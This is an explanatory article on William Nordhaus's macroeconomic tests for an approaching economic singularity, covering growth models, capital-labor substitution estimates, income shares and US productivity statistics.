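# Testing macroeconomic data for an approaching economic singularity

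## The idea of an economic singularity and the statistics used to look for it

An economic singularity is a hypothetical point after which economic growth accelerates far beyond any rate on record and keeps accelerating. The supposed cause is machines that can do the work of people. The labor force grows slowly, but firms can build machines in any number, and an economy that ran on machines alone could use its growing output to build still more of them. William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics at Yale University, asked whether official statistics show such a point approaching. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Nordhaus (2015) derived tests from a growth model and ran them on US data. Nordhaus (2017) revised the paper under the same title and changed some of the tests. The *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*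 published the final version (Nordhaus 2021). All three versions conclude that the singularity is not near.

Nordhaus describes the singularity as a boundary that rapid progress in information technology and artificial intelligence (AI) might cross, after which "an ever-increasing pace of improvements" would cascade through the economy. Nordhaus chose to date the crossing to the moment when economic growth passes 20 percent a year. At that rate an economy doubles its output in less than four years, compared with 35 years at 2 percent growth.

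Economists have more often worried about the opposite, stagnation. Nordhaus traces that worry from Thomas Malthus to Robert Gordon, who argued in his 2016 history of American growth that a decline in fundamental inventions may slow the economy. In Nordhaus's model, stagnation means that output per person stops growing. Steady growth lies between the extremes. Output rises by the same percentage every year, as the standard macroeconomic models assume.

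In an economic singularity, the growth rate itself keeps rising. Steady growth is easy to mistake for this because compounding also produces a curve that bends upward. Growth at a constant 2 percent a year, for example, multiplies output sevenfold in a century. The introduction to the 2021 article, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reproduces, mentions a forecast by the consulting firm Accenture that AI would double growth within two decades. A rise from 2 to 4 percent would be momentous, but if the rate then stayed at 4 percent, the economy would still be growing steadily rather than approaching a singularity.

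Nordhaus argues that a singularity would also differ from steam and electricity, which multiplied human work, because it would replace what is unique in that work, namely intelligence. The 2017 revision illustrates this with aircraft. Reducing a plane's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but reducing it from one to none makes output per pilot infinite, and the supply of pilots no longer limits the number of flights.

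### Machine intelligence and economic output

Economists took the word "singularity" from mathematicians and computer scientists, who use it differently. In 1965 the mathematician Irving Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses people in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil, like others, projects from the falling cost of computing that machines will match and then exceed human abilities.

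The milestones on that road are technical. Nordhaus cites an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^18 computations per second, against 93 × 10^15 for the fastest supercomputer of 2016, and adds that speed does not easily translate into intelligence. These figures don't measure output, so forecasting growth from them requires an economic argument. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both computer science and economics, believed in 1965 that computers would soon be able to do anything a person can do, but that productivity would rise without greatly accelerating. Nordhaus thinks Simon was wrong about productivity, which would probably accelerate greatly if computers gained those abilities. In Nordhaus's own model, which has no measure of intelligence, growth takes off when capital improves fast enough and substitutes easily enough for labor.

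Nordhaus's central objection to arguments from computing power is that progress in one product counts toward total growth only in proportion to what people spend on it. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014, but this does not necessarily imply anything about the growth of the whole economy. Production also needs labor, energy and materials, and Nordhaus remarks that consumers "cannot eat the electronic output" of their iPhones.

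In Nordhaus's figures, for example, information-processing equipment accounted for about 2 percent of spending in 2000, and its price was falling by about 10 percent a year relative to other goods. Multiplying the two gives a contribution to growth of about 0.2 percentage points a year. If engineers had doubled the pace of improvement, the contribution would have been about 0.4 points, a useful gain but far from explosive growth.

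The objection does not rule out a rise in the 2 percent weight. Whether the weight rises depends on the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs (or, as here, two goods) when their relative price changes by one percent. Suppose that σ is 1.25 and that computers become 10 percent cheaper each year relative to other goods. Buyers then raise the relative quantity by about 12.5 percent a year, so the ratio of spending on computers to other spending grows by about 2.5 percent a year. The share would then reach 2.6 percent after a decade, close to what Nordhaus found had happened. With σ below one, the share would shrink as prices fell, and computing would matter less to growth however cheap it became. The dispute therefore depends far more on shares of spending and income, which government statisticians measure, than on the speed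 of chips.

### The basic statistics

An imaginary island that produces only bread can illustrate the measures. In the first year, its bakers work 100,000 hours and bake a million loaves, which sell for $1 each. Of the $1 million in sales, $600,000 goes to wages and $400,000 to the owners of the buildings, the ovens and the computers that control them, which together would cost $3 million to replace. In the second year, the island adds some working hours and equipment, and prices stay the same.

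| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output (loaves) | 1,000,000 | 1,050,000 | +5% |
| Hours worked | 100,000 | 101,000 | +1% |
| Capital stock | $3,000,000 | $3,120,000 | +4% |
| Labor productivity (loaves per hour) | 10.0 | 10.4 | +4% |
| Capital-output ratio | 3.00 | 2.97 | −1% |
| Capital share of income | 40% | 40% | none |

Output is what the island produces, adjusted for inflation. If bakers raised their price to $1.10 for the same loaves, their revenue would rise without any increase in output. Labor productivity is output per hour worked. The labor share is the part of income that goes to labor, and the capital share is the rest. The capital-output ratio is the capital stock divided by a year's output.

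Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to labor and capital combined. Hours and ovens have no common unit, so statisticians weight the growth of each by its share of income. On the island, hours (with a weight of 0.6) grew by 1 percent and capital (with a weight of 0.4) grew by 4 percent, so combined inputs grew by 2.2 percent. Output grew by 5 percent, and the 2.8 percentage points that input growth does not explain are TFP growth.

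The same example shows why labor productivity and TFP can grow at different rates. In the second year, the island had about 3 percent more capital per hour of work. With a weight of 0.4, that accounts for 1.2 percentage points of the 4 percent rise in labor productivity, and TFP accounts for the other 2.8. If the bakers had bought even more ovens of the old kind, labor productivity would have risen further with no further change in TFP. The official figures for the United States also include a term for changes in the age, education and sex of the workforce. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), labor productivity in private nonfarm business rose by 2.2 percent in 2025. More capital per hour contributed 0.9 points, the composition of the workforce 0.4 and TFP 0.8, which don't add up to exactly 2.2 because of rounding.

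Computers complicate the measurement of capital. Suppose that $150,000 of the island's $3 million of capital, or 5 percent, is information capital, meaning computers, communications equipment and software. If the bakers replace every computer with a model that costs the same and does twice as much, the dollar value of the computers is unchanged, but the stock of computers doubles in efficiency units, which count capital by what it can do. Statisticians convert dollars to efficiency units using a quality-adjusted price, which treats an improvement at the same sticker price as a price fall, in this case of one half. Any error in that adjustment carries over into real output, TFP and the capital-output ratio. Nordhaus pointed out in 2015 that tests based on shares of income or shares of the capital stock at current cost are largely immune to this problem, because those shares are ratios of one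 sum of money to another.

### Publishers and delays

Two US agencies produce nearly all of these figures. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles the national accounts, the official statistics of output, income, spending and capital. It normally publishes three estimates of each quarter's gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output, over three months. For the quarter that ended on September 30, 2026, BEA's *Release Schedule* listed the first estimate for October 29, the second for November 25 and the third for December 23. Corporate profits, a large part of capital income, first appear in the second estimate, so data on who receives the income come out later than data on its total.

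The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes labor productivity every quarter. In the second quarter of 2026, output rose by 1.7 percent and hours by 0.3 percent, so productivity rose by 1.4 percent, according to the BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). These are annualized rates, meaning the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a year, and they cover nonfarm business, which Nordhaus considers better measured than the economy as a whole. The first figure for the third quarter came on November 5, about five weeks after the quarter ended, and showed a rise of 3.6 percent, as Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported. Compared with the same quarter of 2025, however, productivity had risen by only 2.1 percent, according to the BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Annualizing magnifies one-off fluctuations in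 a single quarter, so the comparison over a year is a better way to look for a lasting acceleration.

TFP data come out more slowly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes them once a year, and it released the 2025 figure, a rise of 0.8 percent, on March 19, 2026. The BLS report *Revised total factor productivity 2024* (2025) raised the 2024 growth rate for private business by 0.2 percentage points, to 1.5 percent, nine months after first publication. TFP in private nonfarm business grew by 0.6 percent a year from 2007 to 2019 and by 1.0 percent a year from 2019 to 2025, so a one-year revision of this size is half the difference in average annual growth between the two business cycles.

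Detailed figures on capital are published last. BEA estimates the stock of each type of asset once a year, and when BLS released its TFP figure in March 2026, its detailed capital data ended in 2024. If spending on information capital had surged in early 2025, those data would still not have shown it more than a year later.

Sometimes official estimates are canceled or delayed. After the 43-day government shutdown in the autumn of 2025, BEA (2025) canceled its first estimate of third-quarter GDP and moved the initial release to December 23. According to The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds*, the productivity figure for that quarter came out on January 8, 2026, two months late. It showed growth of 4.9 percent at an annualized rate and 1.9 percent over the year.

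### The six tests

Nordhaus looks for a singularity on the supply side of the economy, that is, in how firms produce. Consumers could also speed up growth by shifting their spending toward fast-improving goods, but in the model this can lift total growth only as far as the growth rate of the fastest-improving sector. When information capital replaces labor in production, and also helps to produce more information capital, the model has no such ceiling. The 2017 revision derives six signs of that process:

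1. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above one.
2. The growth rate of productivity is rising.
3. Capital takes a rising share of national income.
4. The capital-output ratio, with capital in efficiency units, is rising at an accelerating pace.
5. Information capital makes up a rising share of the capital stock.
6. Mismeasurement is hiding rapid growth, which would show up as faster TFP growth in industries outside information technology.

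The 2015 list had no separate tests for substitution or mismeasurement, but it included two others, an ever faster fall in the prices of capital goods and an acceleration of wages. Wages are included because in the model they soar as the singularity approaches, even though labor's share of income falls toward zero. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* attributes to the published 2021 article the same six signs that appear in the 2017 revision.

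In both the 2015 and the 2017 versions, Nordhaus hoped the tests would let economists keep "a running scoreboard" of whether the economy is stagnating, accelerating or growing steadily. In the published introduction, he wrote that tests can give "early warning signs". This is a stronger claim, since a scoreboard can be useful even if it records a change only after the fact. The Stanford group now keeps such a scoreboard and updates it monthly. It uses three of Nordhaus's six tests (productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information capital) and adds its own measures, including interest rates and energy use.

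## The growth model that says what the data should show

Nordhaus's tests come from a small change to the standard model of economic growth. The standard model has one product, which people can consume or install as capital, and two inputs, capital and labor. People save a constant fraction of output. In the 2017 revision, the source of his figures in this section, Nordhaus kept all of this but let technology improve only capital. "Capital" here means information capital, and "labor" means everything else production needs, including buildings and land. In most growth models, technology improves labor instead. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory, Trammell and Korinek (2023) put that improvement at about 2 percent a year in rich countries since the Industrial Revolution.

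### The equations

Output depends on the two inputs through a constant-elasticity function, so called because σ is the same whatever the mix of inputs:

Y = [a(AK)^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K is the number of machines, A is what each machine can do, and L is labor, so AK is capital in efficiency units. The constant a, between zero and one, sets how strongly output depends on capital. A grows at the rate h and labor at the rate n. Each year people save a fraction s of output and add it to the capital stock, while a fraction δ of the stock wears out, so capital grows at the rate sY/K − δ.

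Output growth is then a weighted average of the growth of the two inputs:

growth of Y = α(h + growth of K) + (1 − α)n

The weight α is the percentage by which output rises when effective capital rises by one percent. Nobody can observe α directly, so Nordhaus uses capital's share of income in its place. The two are equal in a competitive economy, because each machine earns what it adds to output, but they can differ where firms have market power.

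Suppose capital's share is 30 percent, machines improve by 10 percent a year, their number grows by 3 percent and labor is constant. Effective capital then grows by 13 percent and output by 0.3 × 13 = 3.9 percent. Statisticians who adjust fully for quality would attribute all of this growth to capital and find no TFP growth. If they missed the improvement in machines, they would attribute only 0.9 percentage points to capital and report TFP growth of 3 percent. This is why Nordhaus looks for hidden progress in the TFP of industries that use computers, and why labor productivity is the safer measure of acceleration in this model.

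The capital share itself obeys a simple rule. Dividing capital's income by labor's gives

α/(1 − α) = [a/(1 − a)] × (AK/L)^ρ

The left side is the odds of the capital share, which are 1 when the share is 50 percent and 4 when it is 80 percent. Taking logarithms turns the power into a multiple, so every year

change in the log odds of α = [(σ − 1)/σ] × (h + growth of K − n)

Log odds suit this purpose because they can rise without limit, while a share that kept growing by a fixed percentage would eventually pass 100 percent. As with spending on computers, the input that becomes cheaper takes a growing share when σ is above one. De La Grandville and Solow (2016), in *Capital-labour substitution and economic growth*, trace the importance of σ for the distribution of income to John Hicks's *Theory of Wages* (1932).

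### Substitution below, at and above one

When σ is below one, the multiple (σ − 1)/σ is negative, so faster improvement in machines makes capital's share shrink faster. With σ at 0.5 and the growth rates above, the log odds fall by 0.13 a year. Capital's share drops from 30 to 10 percent in about ten years, and output growth falls from 3.9 to 1.3 percent. Because labor becomes the bottleneck, output eventually grows only as fast as labor does, and output per person stagnates however good the machines become.

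If σ equals one, the production function is Cobb-Douglas and the capital share never changes. Capital and output eventually grow at the same rate, which the growth equation gives as n + αh/(1 − α). With a capital share of 30 percent and machines improving by 10 percent a year, the economy settles at a steady growth rate of about 4.3 percent, which is fast for a rich country.

Above one, the share rises toward 100 percent, and the growth equation puts more and more weight on the faster-growing input. This alone raises output growth. Capital is also a product, so faster output growth means more saving and more machines. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes.

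### Nordhaus's simulation

Nordhaus simulated the case with σ at 1.25, h at 10 percent and constant labor. The multiple (σ − 1)/σ is then 0.2. If the number of machines grows by 3 percent a year, the log odds of the capital share rise by 0.2 × (0.10 + 0.03) = 0.026 a year. At that rate, the capital share takes about 86 years to rise from 30 percent to 80 percent, because its log odds must rise from −0.85 to 1.39.

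That figure is too high, because capital growth would not stay at 3 percent. Output grows faster than capital even at the start, at 3.9 percent, so each year's saving adds a larger percentage to the capital stock. The table compares the simple calculation with a numerical solution for an economy that saves 24 percent of output, starts with capital worth three years' output and loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year. Its capital also starts out growing at 3 percent.

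| Capital share | Year reached, capital growth fixed at 3% | Output growth then | Year reached, saving rate fixed at 24% | Output growth then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 3.9% | 0 | 3.9% |
| 50% | 33 | 6.5% | 29 | 8% |
| 70% | 65 | 9.1% | 51 | 17% |
| 80% | 86 | 10.4% | 61 | 25% |

Without faster accumulation, growth could never exceed 13 percent, the growth rate of effective capital. The extra saving raises growth above Nordhaus's threshold of 20 percent. In Nordhaus's own simulation, growth crosses that threshold at about the time capital's share passes 80 percent, and after about 70 years it exceeds 200 percent, the top of the chart's scale.

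These dates depend heavily on capital's initial share of income. In the model, only information capital improves, and all other capital counts as "labor", but the capital-share test uses income from all capital. If information capital began with 5 percent of income rather than 30, its share would take about 167 years to reach 80 percent at the same 2.6 percent a year. Improvements in labor would also slow the process, because the pace depends on how fast effective capital grows relative to effective labor.

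### Growth without technical progress

Economists knew decades before Nordhaus that substitution alone could sustain growth. *The 1956 contribution to economic growth theory by Robert Solow* (De La Grandville, 2007) recounts how Solow worked through three production functions, with elasticities of substitution of 0, 1 and 2, in the paper that founded modern growth theory. When the elasticity is 2, income per person can rise forever without technical progress, provided that people save enough. *Economic growth and macroeconomic dynamics* (Dowrick, Pitchford and Turnovsky, 2004) opens with an essay by John Pitchford on the same link between growth and substitution.

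The condition is demanding. If an economy starts with capital worth one year's income, de La Grandville's formula implies that income per person eventually grows at the rate sα₀^(σ/(σ − 1)) − n, if that is positive, where α₀ is capital's initial share of income. With saving of 20 percent, a capital share of 30 percent and labor growing by 1 percent a year, an elasticity of 2 gives permanent growth of 0.8 percent a year. Permanent growth requires an elasticity above about 1.67. At 1.25, the first term is only 0.05 percent, far below the growth rate of labor. Starting with capital worth three years' income, which is more realistic, would divide that term by three, and then even an elasticity of 2 would not produce permanent growth.

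So an elasticity of 1.25 does not produce a singularity by itself. The takeoff in Nordhaus's simulation comes mostly from the improvement in machines, and Nordhaus notes that slower growth of effective capital delays it greatly. We can therefore infer little about timing from a σ above one unless we also know h.

### Why wages soar

Labor's share of income vanishes in the simulation, but wages grow at increasing rates, reaching 200 percent a year in year 80. Wages rise because capital, although it replaces labor, remains an imperfect substitute for it. As each worker gets more effective capital to work with, the last hour of labor adds more to output. In the constant-elasticity function, the wage is proportional to output per worker raised to the power 1/σ. With σ at 1.25, wages grow at 80 percent of the rate of output per worker. When output per worker grows by 20 percent a year, wages grow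 by 16 percent and labor's share falls by about 4 percent of its level.

This result weakens as machines become easier to substitute for people. If they are perfect substitutes, a worker's labor is worth only as much as that of the machines that could do the same job. Trammell and Korinek show that wages then stop rising unless technology also improves labor. Wages can even fall, as in one of their examples, where better robots draw capital away from the equipment that makes workers productive.

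Average wages can also hide some workers' losses. Nordhaus considers an economy in which machines substitute perfectly for unskilled workers but imperfectly for skilled ones. Unskilled wages then fall in proportion to the price of capital, while skilled wages rise sharply. The historical parallel is the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, people who could quickly add long columns of figures. Employers paid them a premium until adding machines arrived.

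The return on capital also rises. A remark in the 2017 revision that returns and real interest rates would fall to zero conflicts with the revision's own equations. As capital's share approaches 100 percent, output becomes proportional to AK, so the output added by one more machine grows at the rate h. Trammell and Korinek likewise find that the interest rate rises with the productivity of machines.

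### Unbounded growth and infinite output

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. Output in Nordhaus's model never reaches one. Once capital receives nearly all income, output grows at the rate h + sY/K − δ, and Y/K rises at the rate h. With h at 10 percent, the part of growth that comes from saving, sY/K, doubles about every seven years. The growth rate therefore rises without limit, but it is finite at every date, and so is output.

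Output can become enormous even if it stays finite. Suppose that annual saving starts at 25 percent of the capital stock and that 5 percent of the stock wears out each year. Twenty years later, annual saving is about 185 percent of the stock, and output has grown more than 20-million-fold. Economists call this double-exponential growth because the exponent grows exponentially.

A finite-time blow-up requires stronger feedback. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, assumes that the growth rate of machine intelligence is proportional to its level once machines design their successors. Each doubling of intelligence therefore doubles the growth rate, so the next doubling takes half as long. In Kendiukhov's illustration, intelligence initially doubles every 18 months, the historical pace of computer chips. After machines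 take over the design work, the first doubling takes about 1.1 years, the next about 0.5 and the one after that about 0.3. The infinite series of doublings takes 2.2 years in total. If the growth rate depends only on the logarithm of intelligence, growth is again double-exponential, with no finite-time blow-up.

Kendiukhov objects that Nordhaus did not distinguish between the two kinds of singularity. The distinction hardly matters for a threshold of 20 percent growth, since both paths cross it, but it matters a great deal for forecasting. On Nordhaus's path the capital share moves slowly for decades, and such a trend need not precede a blow-up. Kendiukhov treats the infinite value as a sign that another pattern of growth is about to replace the current one, and does not expect anything to become infinite in practice.

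Limited natural resources could prevent both outcomes. Trammell and Korinek add a fixed input, such as land, that always receives 5 percent of income. Full automation of labor then gives steady growth at 20 times the rate of general technical progress. Progress of 1 percent a year would produce growth of 20 percent a year, which meets Nordhaus's definition even though growth does not keep accelerating. Nordhaus doubts that resources must limit growth and points to computing, where the energy needed for one operation has fallen by a factor of about 10 trillion since the 1940s.

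### Machines that do research

In Nordhaus's model, machines produce goods and more machines, but h stays at 10 percent however many machines there are. The idea of an intelligence explosion assumes instead that machines speed up their own improvement. Economists study this with equations for the growth of knowledge. In one that Nordhaus bases on Paul Romer's work, new knowledge is proportional to the resources society devotes to invention, raised to some power. If that power is above one, the growth rate tends to infinity. Nordhaus set this mechanism aside because productivity had not accelerated, and because it assumes that research does not have diminishing returns.

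Charles Jones's equation allows for diminishing returns. In Trammell and Korinek's account of it, with φ as the symbol for the difficulty of finding new ideas,

growth of A = constant × L^λ / A^φ

Here A is general technology, which makes labor more productive, and L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ is below one if researchers duplicate or delay one another's work, and φ is positive if ideas become harder to find as knowledge advances. In the long run, technology grows at λ/φ times the population growth rate.

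Now let machines do the research while production still needs people. Capital K replaces L, and because K grows in line with output, which is itself proportional to AL, the equation becomes

growth of A = constant × L^λ × A^(λ − φ)

If λ exceeds φ, better technology raises its own growth rate and output grows to infinity in finite time; otherwise the feedback dies out. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that λ/φ is about one third for the economy as a whole. At that ratio, automating research alone would raise long-run growth only from one third to one half of the population growth rate, after a temporary surge as capital poured into research. Similar estimates put the ratio at about 5 for computer chips and above 1 for software, which would make growth explosive if those fields needed nothing from the rest of the economy. But they may well depend on it,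 because experiments take time and machines may have to learn from data that only real economic activity produces.

Several of Nordhaus's predictions need not hold under these equations. Research can accelerate growth while σ in production stays below one and labor keeps a substantial share of income. If machines also take over much of production, σ can equal exactly one and capital's share can stay constant. Trammell and Korinek show that output can still blow up in that case if capital matters enough in both research and production. The ratio of capital to output need not rise either, since the two grow together when machines take over only research.

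### Tasks automated one after another

The constant-elasticity function has a single σ, which treats every machine as a partial substitute for every worker. In practice, firms automate particular tasks. Models of this process, which go back to Joseph Zeira, treat output as the result of many tasks, all of them necessary. Machines can do a fraction b of the tasks, and only people can do the rest.

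Trammell and Korinek show that automation acts like an improvement in labor rather than in machines. When b rises, firms spread the same capital over more tasks while workers concentrate on fewer, and each hour of labor relieves a tighter bottleneck. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, capital is abundant, and firms automate 1 percent of the remaining tasks every year, output grows by about 2 percent a year. An economy could therefore move toward complete automation while its growth looked normal.

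The capital share could look normal too. Automation raises it, but capital accumulation lowers it, because capital and labor are gross complements as long as some tasks need people. With the same elasticity of 0.5, the ratio of capital's share to labor's is [b/(1 − b)]² × L/K, where b is the automated fraction of tasks. If firms raise b from 50 to 60 percent while capital per worker grows 2.25-fold, the two effects cancel exactly.

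The change comes when machines can do every task, or when automation outpaces the supply of capital it needs. At that point capital and labor become perfect substitutes at the margin, growth takes off and labor's share begins to fall toward zero. Nordhaus accepts that new tasks keep appearing and that this prolongs the race between machines and people, but argues that superintelligent machines would automate tasks faster than people could invent them. An estimate of σ from past data would not show how close that point was.

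The table shows how the predictions differ, leaving out mismeasurement, which concerns the quality of the data. Rising productivity growth is the only sign all three mechanisms eventually produce, and in the task model it may appear only once automation is nearly complete.

| Sign | Nordhaus's model | Machines do research, people still needed in production | Tasks automated one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
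| σ between capital and labor | Above one throughout | Can stay below one | Below one until the changeover |
| Productivity growth | Rises gradually, then steeply | Rises, without limit if research feedback is strong | Can be steady until the changeover |
| Capital share of income | Rises toward 100% | Need not rise | Can be flat, then rises toward 100% |
| Capital-output ratio in efficiency units | Rises at an accelerating pace | Roughly constant | Can be roughly constant until the changeover |
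| Information capital's share of the capital stock | Rises toward 100% | No definite prediction | No definite prediction |

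## Estimating how easily information capital replaces labor

In 1961 Kenneth Arrow and three colleagues introduced the constant-elasticity production function and estimated σ for a range of industries, getting mostly values below one. Ernst Berndt tried other estimation methods in 1976 and got values centered on 1.2. Much of the disagreement in this literature comes from such differences in method. Nordhaus reviewed the literature in the 2017 revision and found no consistent answer, although his growth model takes off only if σ is above one.

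### From income shares to an elasticity

A firm that minimizes its costs uses more capital per hour of work when labor becomes more expensive relative to capital. With a constant elasticity, this relation is a straight line in logarithms:

log(K/L) = constant + σ × log(w/r)

Here w is the hourly wage and r is the cost of using a unit of capital for a year. An economist with data on all four quantities can fit the line and read σ off its slope. But firms own most of their machines, so r rarely appears in any record. The growth model's equation for the capital share avoids the problem:

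log odds of capital's share = constant + [(σ − 1)/σ] × log(K/L)

If the slope of this line is b, then σ = 1/(1 − b).

Suppose that capital per hour grows by 2 percent a year for 35 years, which roughly doubles it, while capital's share of income rises from 30 to 32 percent. The log odds of the share rise by 0.09 and the logarithm of K/L by 0.70, so the slope is 0.13 and σ is 1.15, which makes capital and labor substitutes. If the share had instead fallen by the same two points, to 28 percent, σ would be 0.88 and they would be complements.

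### The trend in technology

The calculation above assumes that technology improved capital and labor at the same rate. If it did not, the equation should use the ratio of effective capital to effective labor, which adds a term for the difference in efficiency. Nobody observes that difference, so researchers either assume that it is constant and leave the term out, or assume that it changes by the same percentage every year and add a time trend.

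Nordhaus did both, using Bureau of Labor Statistics data for US nonfarm business. He also ran each regression with a correction for errors that persist from one year to the next. The table gives his estimates of σ, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Period | No trend | No trend, corrected | Trend | Trend, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–2014 | 1.08 (0.02) | 1.12 (0.09) | 0.66 (0.09) | 0.75 (0.13) |
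| 1948–1965 | 0.93 (0.07) | 0.97 (0.15) | 0.48 (0.13) | 0.54 (0.19) |
| 1965–2014 | 1.19 (0.04) | 1.27 (0.17) | 0.83 (0.16) | 0.85 (0.19) |

For the whole period, the estimate of σ is 1.08 without a trend and below one with a trend. Capital's share moves slowly, so each year's error is not independent of the last. Without a correction for this, the 1.08 is 3.5 standard errors above one. With the correction, it is only 1.3 standard errors above one, and the estimate with a trend is 1.9 standard errors below one.

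Adding a trend removes the long-run movement of both variables, so the estimate of σ depends on whether capital's share was unusually high in years when capital per hour was unusually high. Many of those years are recessions, when profits fall and firms cut hours faster than they scrap machines. This pushes the estimate below one even if firms would readily replace workers over a decade. Without a trend, everything that moved income shares over 66 years counts as substitution, including changes in market power.

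The estimates for 1965–2014 are higher than those for 1948–1965 in every column. Capital per worker rose through most of the twentieth century, while labor's share of US income rose gradually from 1929 to 1980 and then fell. If technology was neutral throughout, σ must have been below one before 1980 and above one afterward. But σ could equally have stayed constant while the direction of technical change shifted. Nordhaus rated this test ambiguous and wrote that the data provide weak evidence, if any.

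### Why one economy's history cannot settle the question

More years of data would not remove the ambiguity. Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez proved in *Measurement of the Elasticity of Factor Substitution and Bias of Technical Change* (1978) that a single economy's record of output, inputs and prices is consistent with any elasticity, unless the researcher restricts how technology may change. For example, every row of this table produces exactly the history of the imaginary economy above, whose capital share rose from 30 to 32 percent as capital per hour doubled.

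| σ | Required difference in technical progress |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Labor's efficiency grows 2.3 points a year faster than capital's |
| 0.8 | Labor's efficiency grows 3.1 points a year faster |
| 1.15 | None |
| 1.5 | Labor's efficiency grows 1.2 points a year faster |
| 2.0 | Labor's efficiency grows 1.5 points a year faster |

The estimated elasticity can be 0.5 or 1.5 depending on a difference of about one percentage point a year in a rate that can't be observed. The row with no difference isn't a natural starting point either, because a regression without a trend rules out the labor-improving progress on which most growth models rely.

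### Evidence from countries, plants and past studies

Researchers can avoid this problem by using differences in wages or capital prices that technology did not cause. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman (2014) found that labor's share fell by about 5 percentage points worldwide between 1975 and 2012. They estimated σ at about 1.25, the value in Nordhaus's simulation, from differences between countries in how fast investment goods became cheaper. Their method works if technology was no more biased toward capital in the countries where these prices fell fastest. That is doubtful, since a country that adopts computers quickly may well have both a faster fall in prices and technology more biased toward capital.

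Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval (2014) instead compared American factories in places with different wages. A plant in a high-wage city has more reason to save labor than a similar plant elsewhere. An industry responds more strongly to wages than its individual plants do, because plants that use little labor also gain customers when wages rise. In the simplest case, σ for the industry is a weighted average of σ inside plants and the elasticity of demand between their products. If σ inside plants is 0.5 and the demand elasticity is 3, with a weight of 10 percent on the demand elasticity, the industry's σ is 0.75. Oberfield and Raval estimated a σ of about 0.7 for US manufacturing.

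Surveys of the literature also favor values below one. Robert Chirinko (2008) concluded that the evidence favors a value between 0.4 and 0.6. Michael Knoblach, Martin Roessler and Patrick Zwerschke (2020) conducted a meta-analysis of studies of the United States and estimated a long-run range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the whole economy. They traced much of the disagreement between studies to the choice of equation and the treatment of technical change, which also divides Nordhaus's table.

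The largest of these exercises is *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (2022), in which Sebastian Gechert and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, close to one, but they concluded that publication bias had inflated it. An imprecise study can miss the true σ widely in either direction. A researcher who gets a negative estimate knows it is impossible and tends to try another specification, while one who gets 1.8 may publish it. Imprecise studies then report higher values on average than precise ones, and researchers can use the size of that gap to estimate how much to subtract. Gechert and colleagues made this correction, gave preference to disaggregated data and to methods that use firms' demand for capital as well as labor, and put σ at 0.3. Publication bias accounts for at least half of the drop.

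The estimate of 0.3 depends on a judgment about which methods are better, so it is less secure than the finding that the raw average is too high. For capital as a whole, though, this evidence makes the test less ambiguous than Nordhaus's conclusion suggests, and it is evidence against a singularity.

### Computers and software

The capital in those studies is mostly buildings and trucks, whereas the growth model concerns information capital. Nordhaus found only one major study of how easily information capital replaces other inputs, by Sanjeev Dewan and Chung-ki Min in 1997. They estimated an elasticity of substitution slightly above one, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from one.

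He therefore made a rough calculation from the national accounts. Suppose the price of computers falls by 40 percent relative to other capital goods, in logarithms, and the log odds of their share in the value of the capital stock fall by 0.16. The elasticity is then 1 − 0.16/0.40 = 0.6. (The formula printed in the 2017 appendix omits the "one minus", but its tabulated values make sense only with it.)

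| Asset | 1965–1989 | 1989–2000 | 2000–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 1.33 | 1.05 | 0.60 |
| Communication equipment | 2.05 | 1.08 | 0.60 |
| Software | 2.65 | 3.64 | 1.25 |
| Research and development | 2.96 | 387.32 | 1.93 |

The elasticity for computers fell below one after 2000, while the elasticity for software stayed above one. The decimal places make these estimates look more reliable than they are. The estimate for research and development is 387 because the relative price barely moved, so the calculation divides by a number close to zero. More important, the elasticities measure how easily information capital replaces other capital, not labor, so a firm that buys software instead of filing cabinets raises the elasticity without replacing any workers.

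For an asset whose price is falling, the estimated elasticity is above one whenever the asset's share of the capital stock rises, whatever made the share rise. Errors in the price index do not change whether the estimate is above one, as long as the true price also fell. For example, if software prices really fell twice as fast as the official index after 2000, the elasticity would be 1.125 instead of 1.25. The calculation therefore adds little to looking directly at the share of information capital, which is a separate test on Nordhaus's list.

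Comparing software with labor requires data on firms that own software and pay different wages. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Aum and Shin (2022) used such data from South Korea, where accounting rules require companies to list purchased software as an asset. They extended Oberfield and Raval's method to cover labor, equipment and software. Wages vary between Korean regions, and Aum and Shin assumed that equipment and software cost about the same everywhere, so they could estimate a separate elasticity for each kind of capital from how firms respond to higher wages. The elasticity was 0.5 for equipment, in line with other studies of plants and firms, and 1.7 for software.

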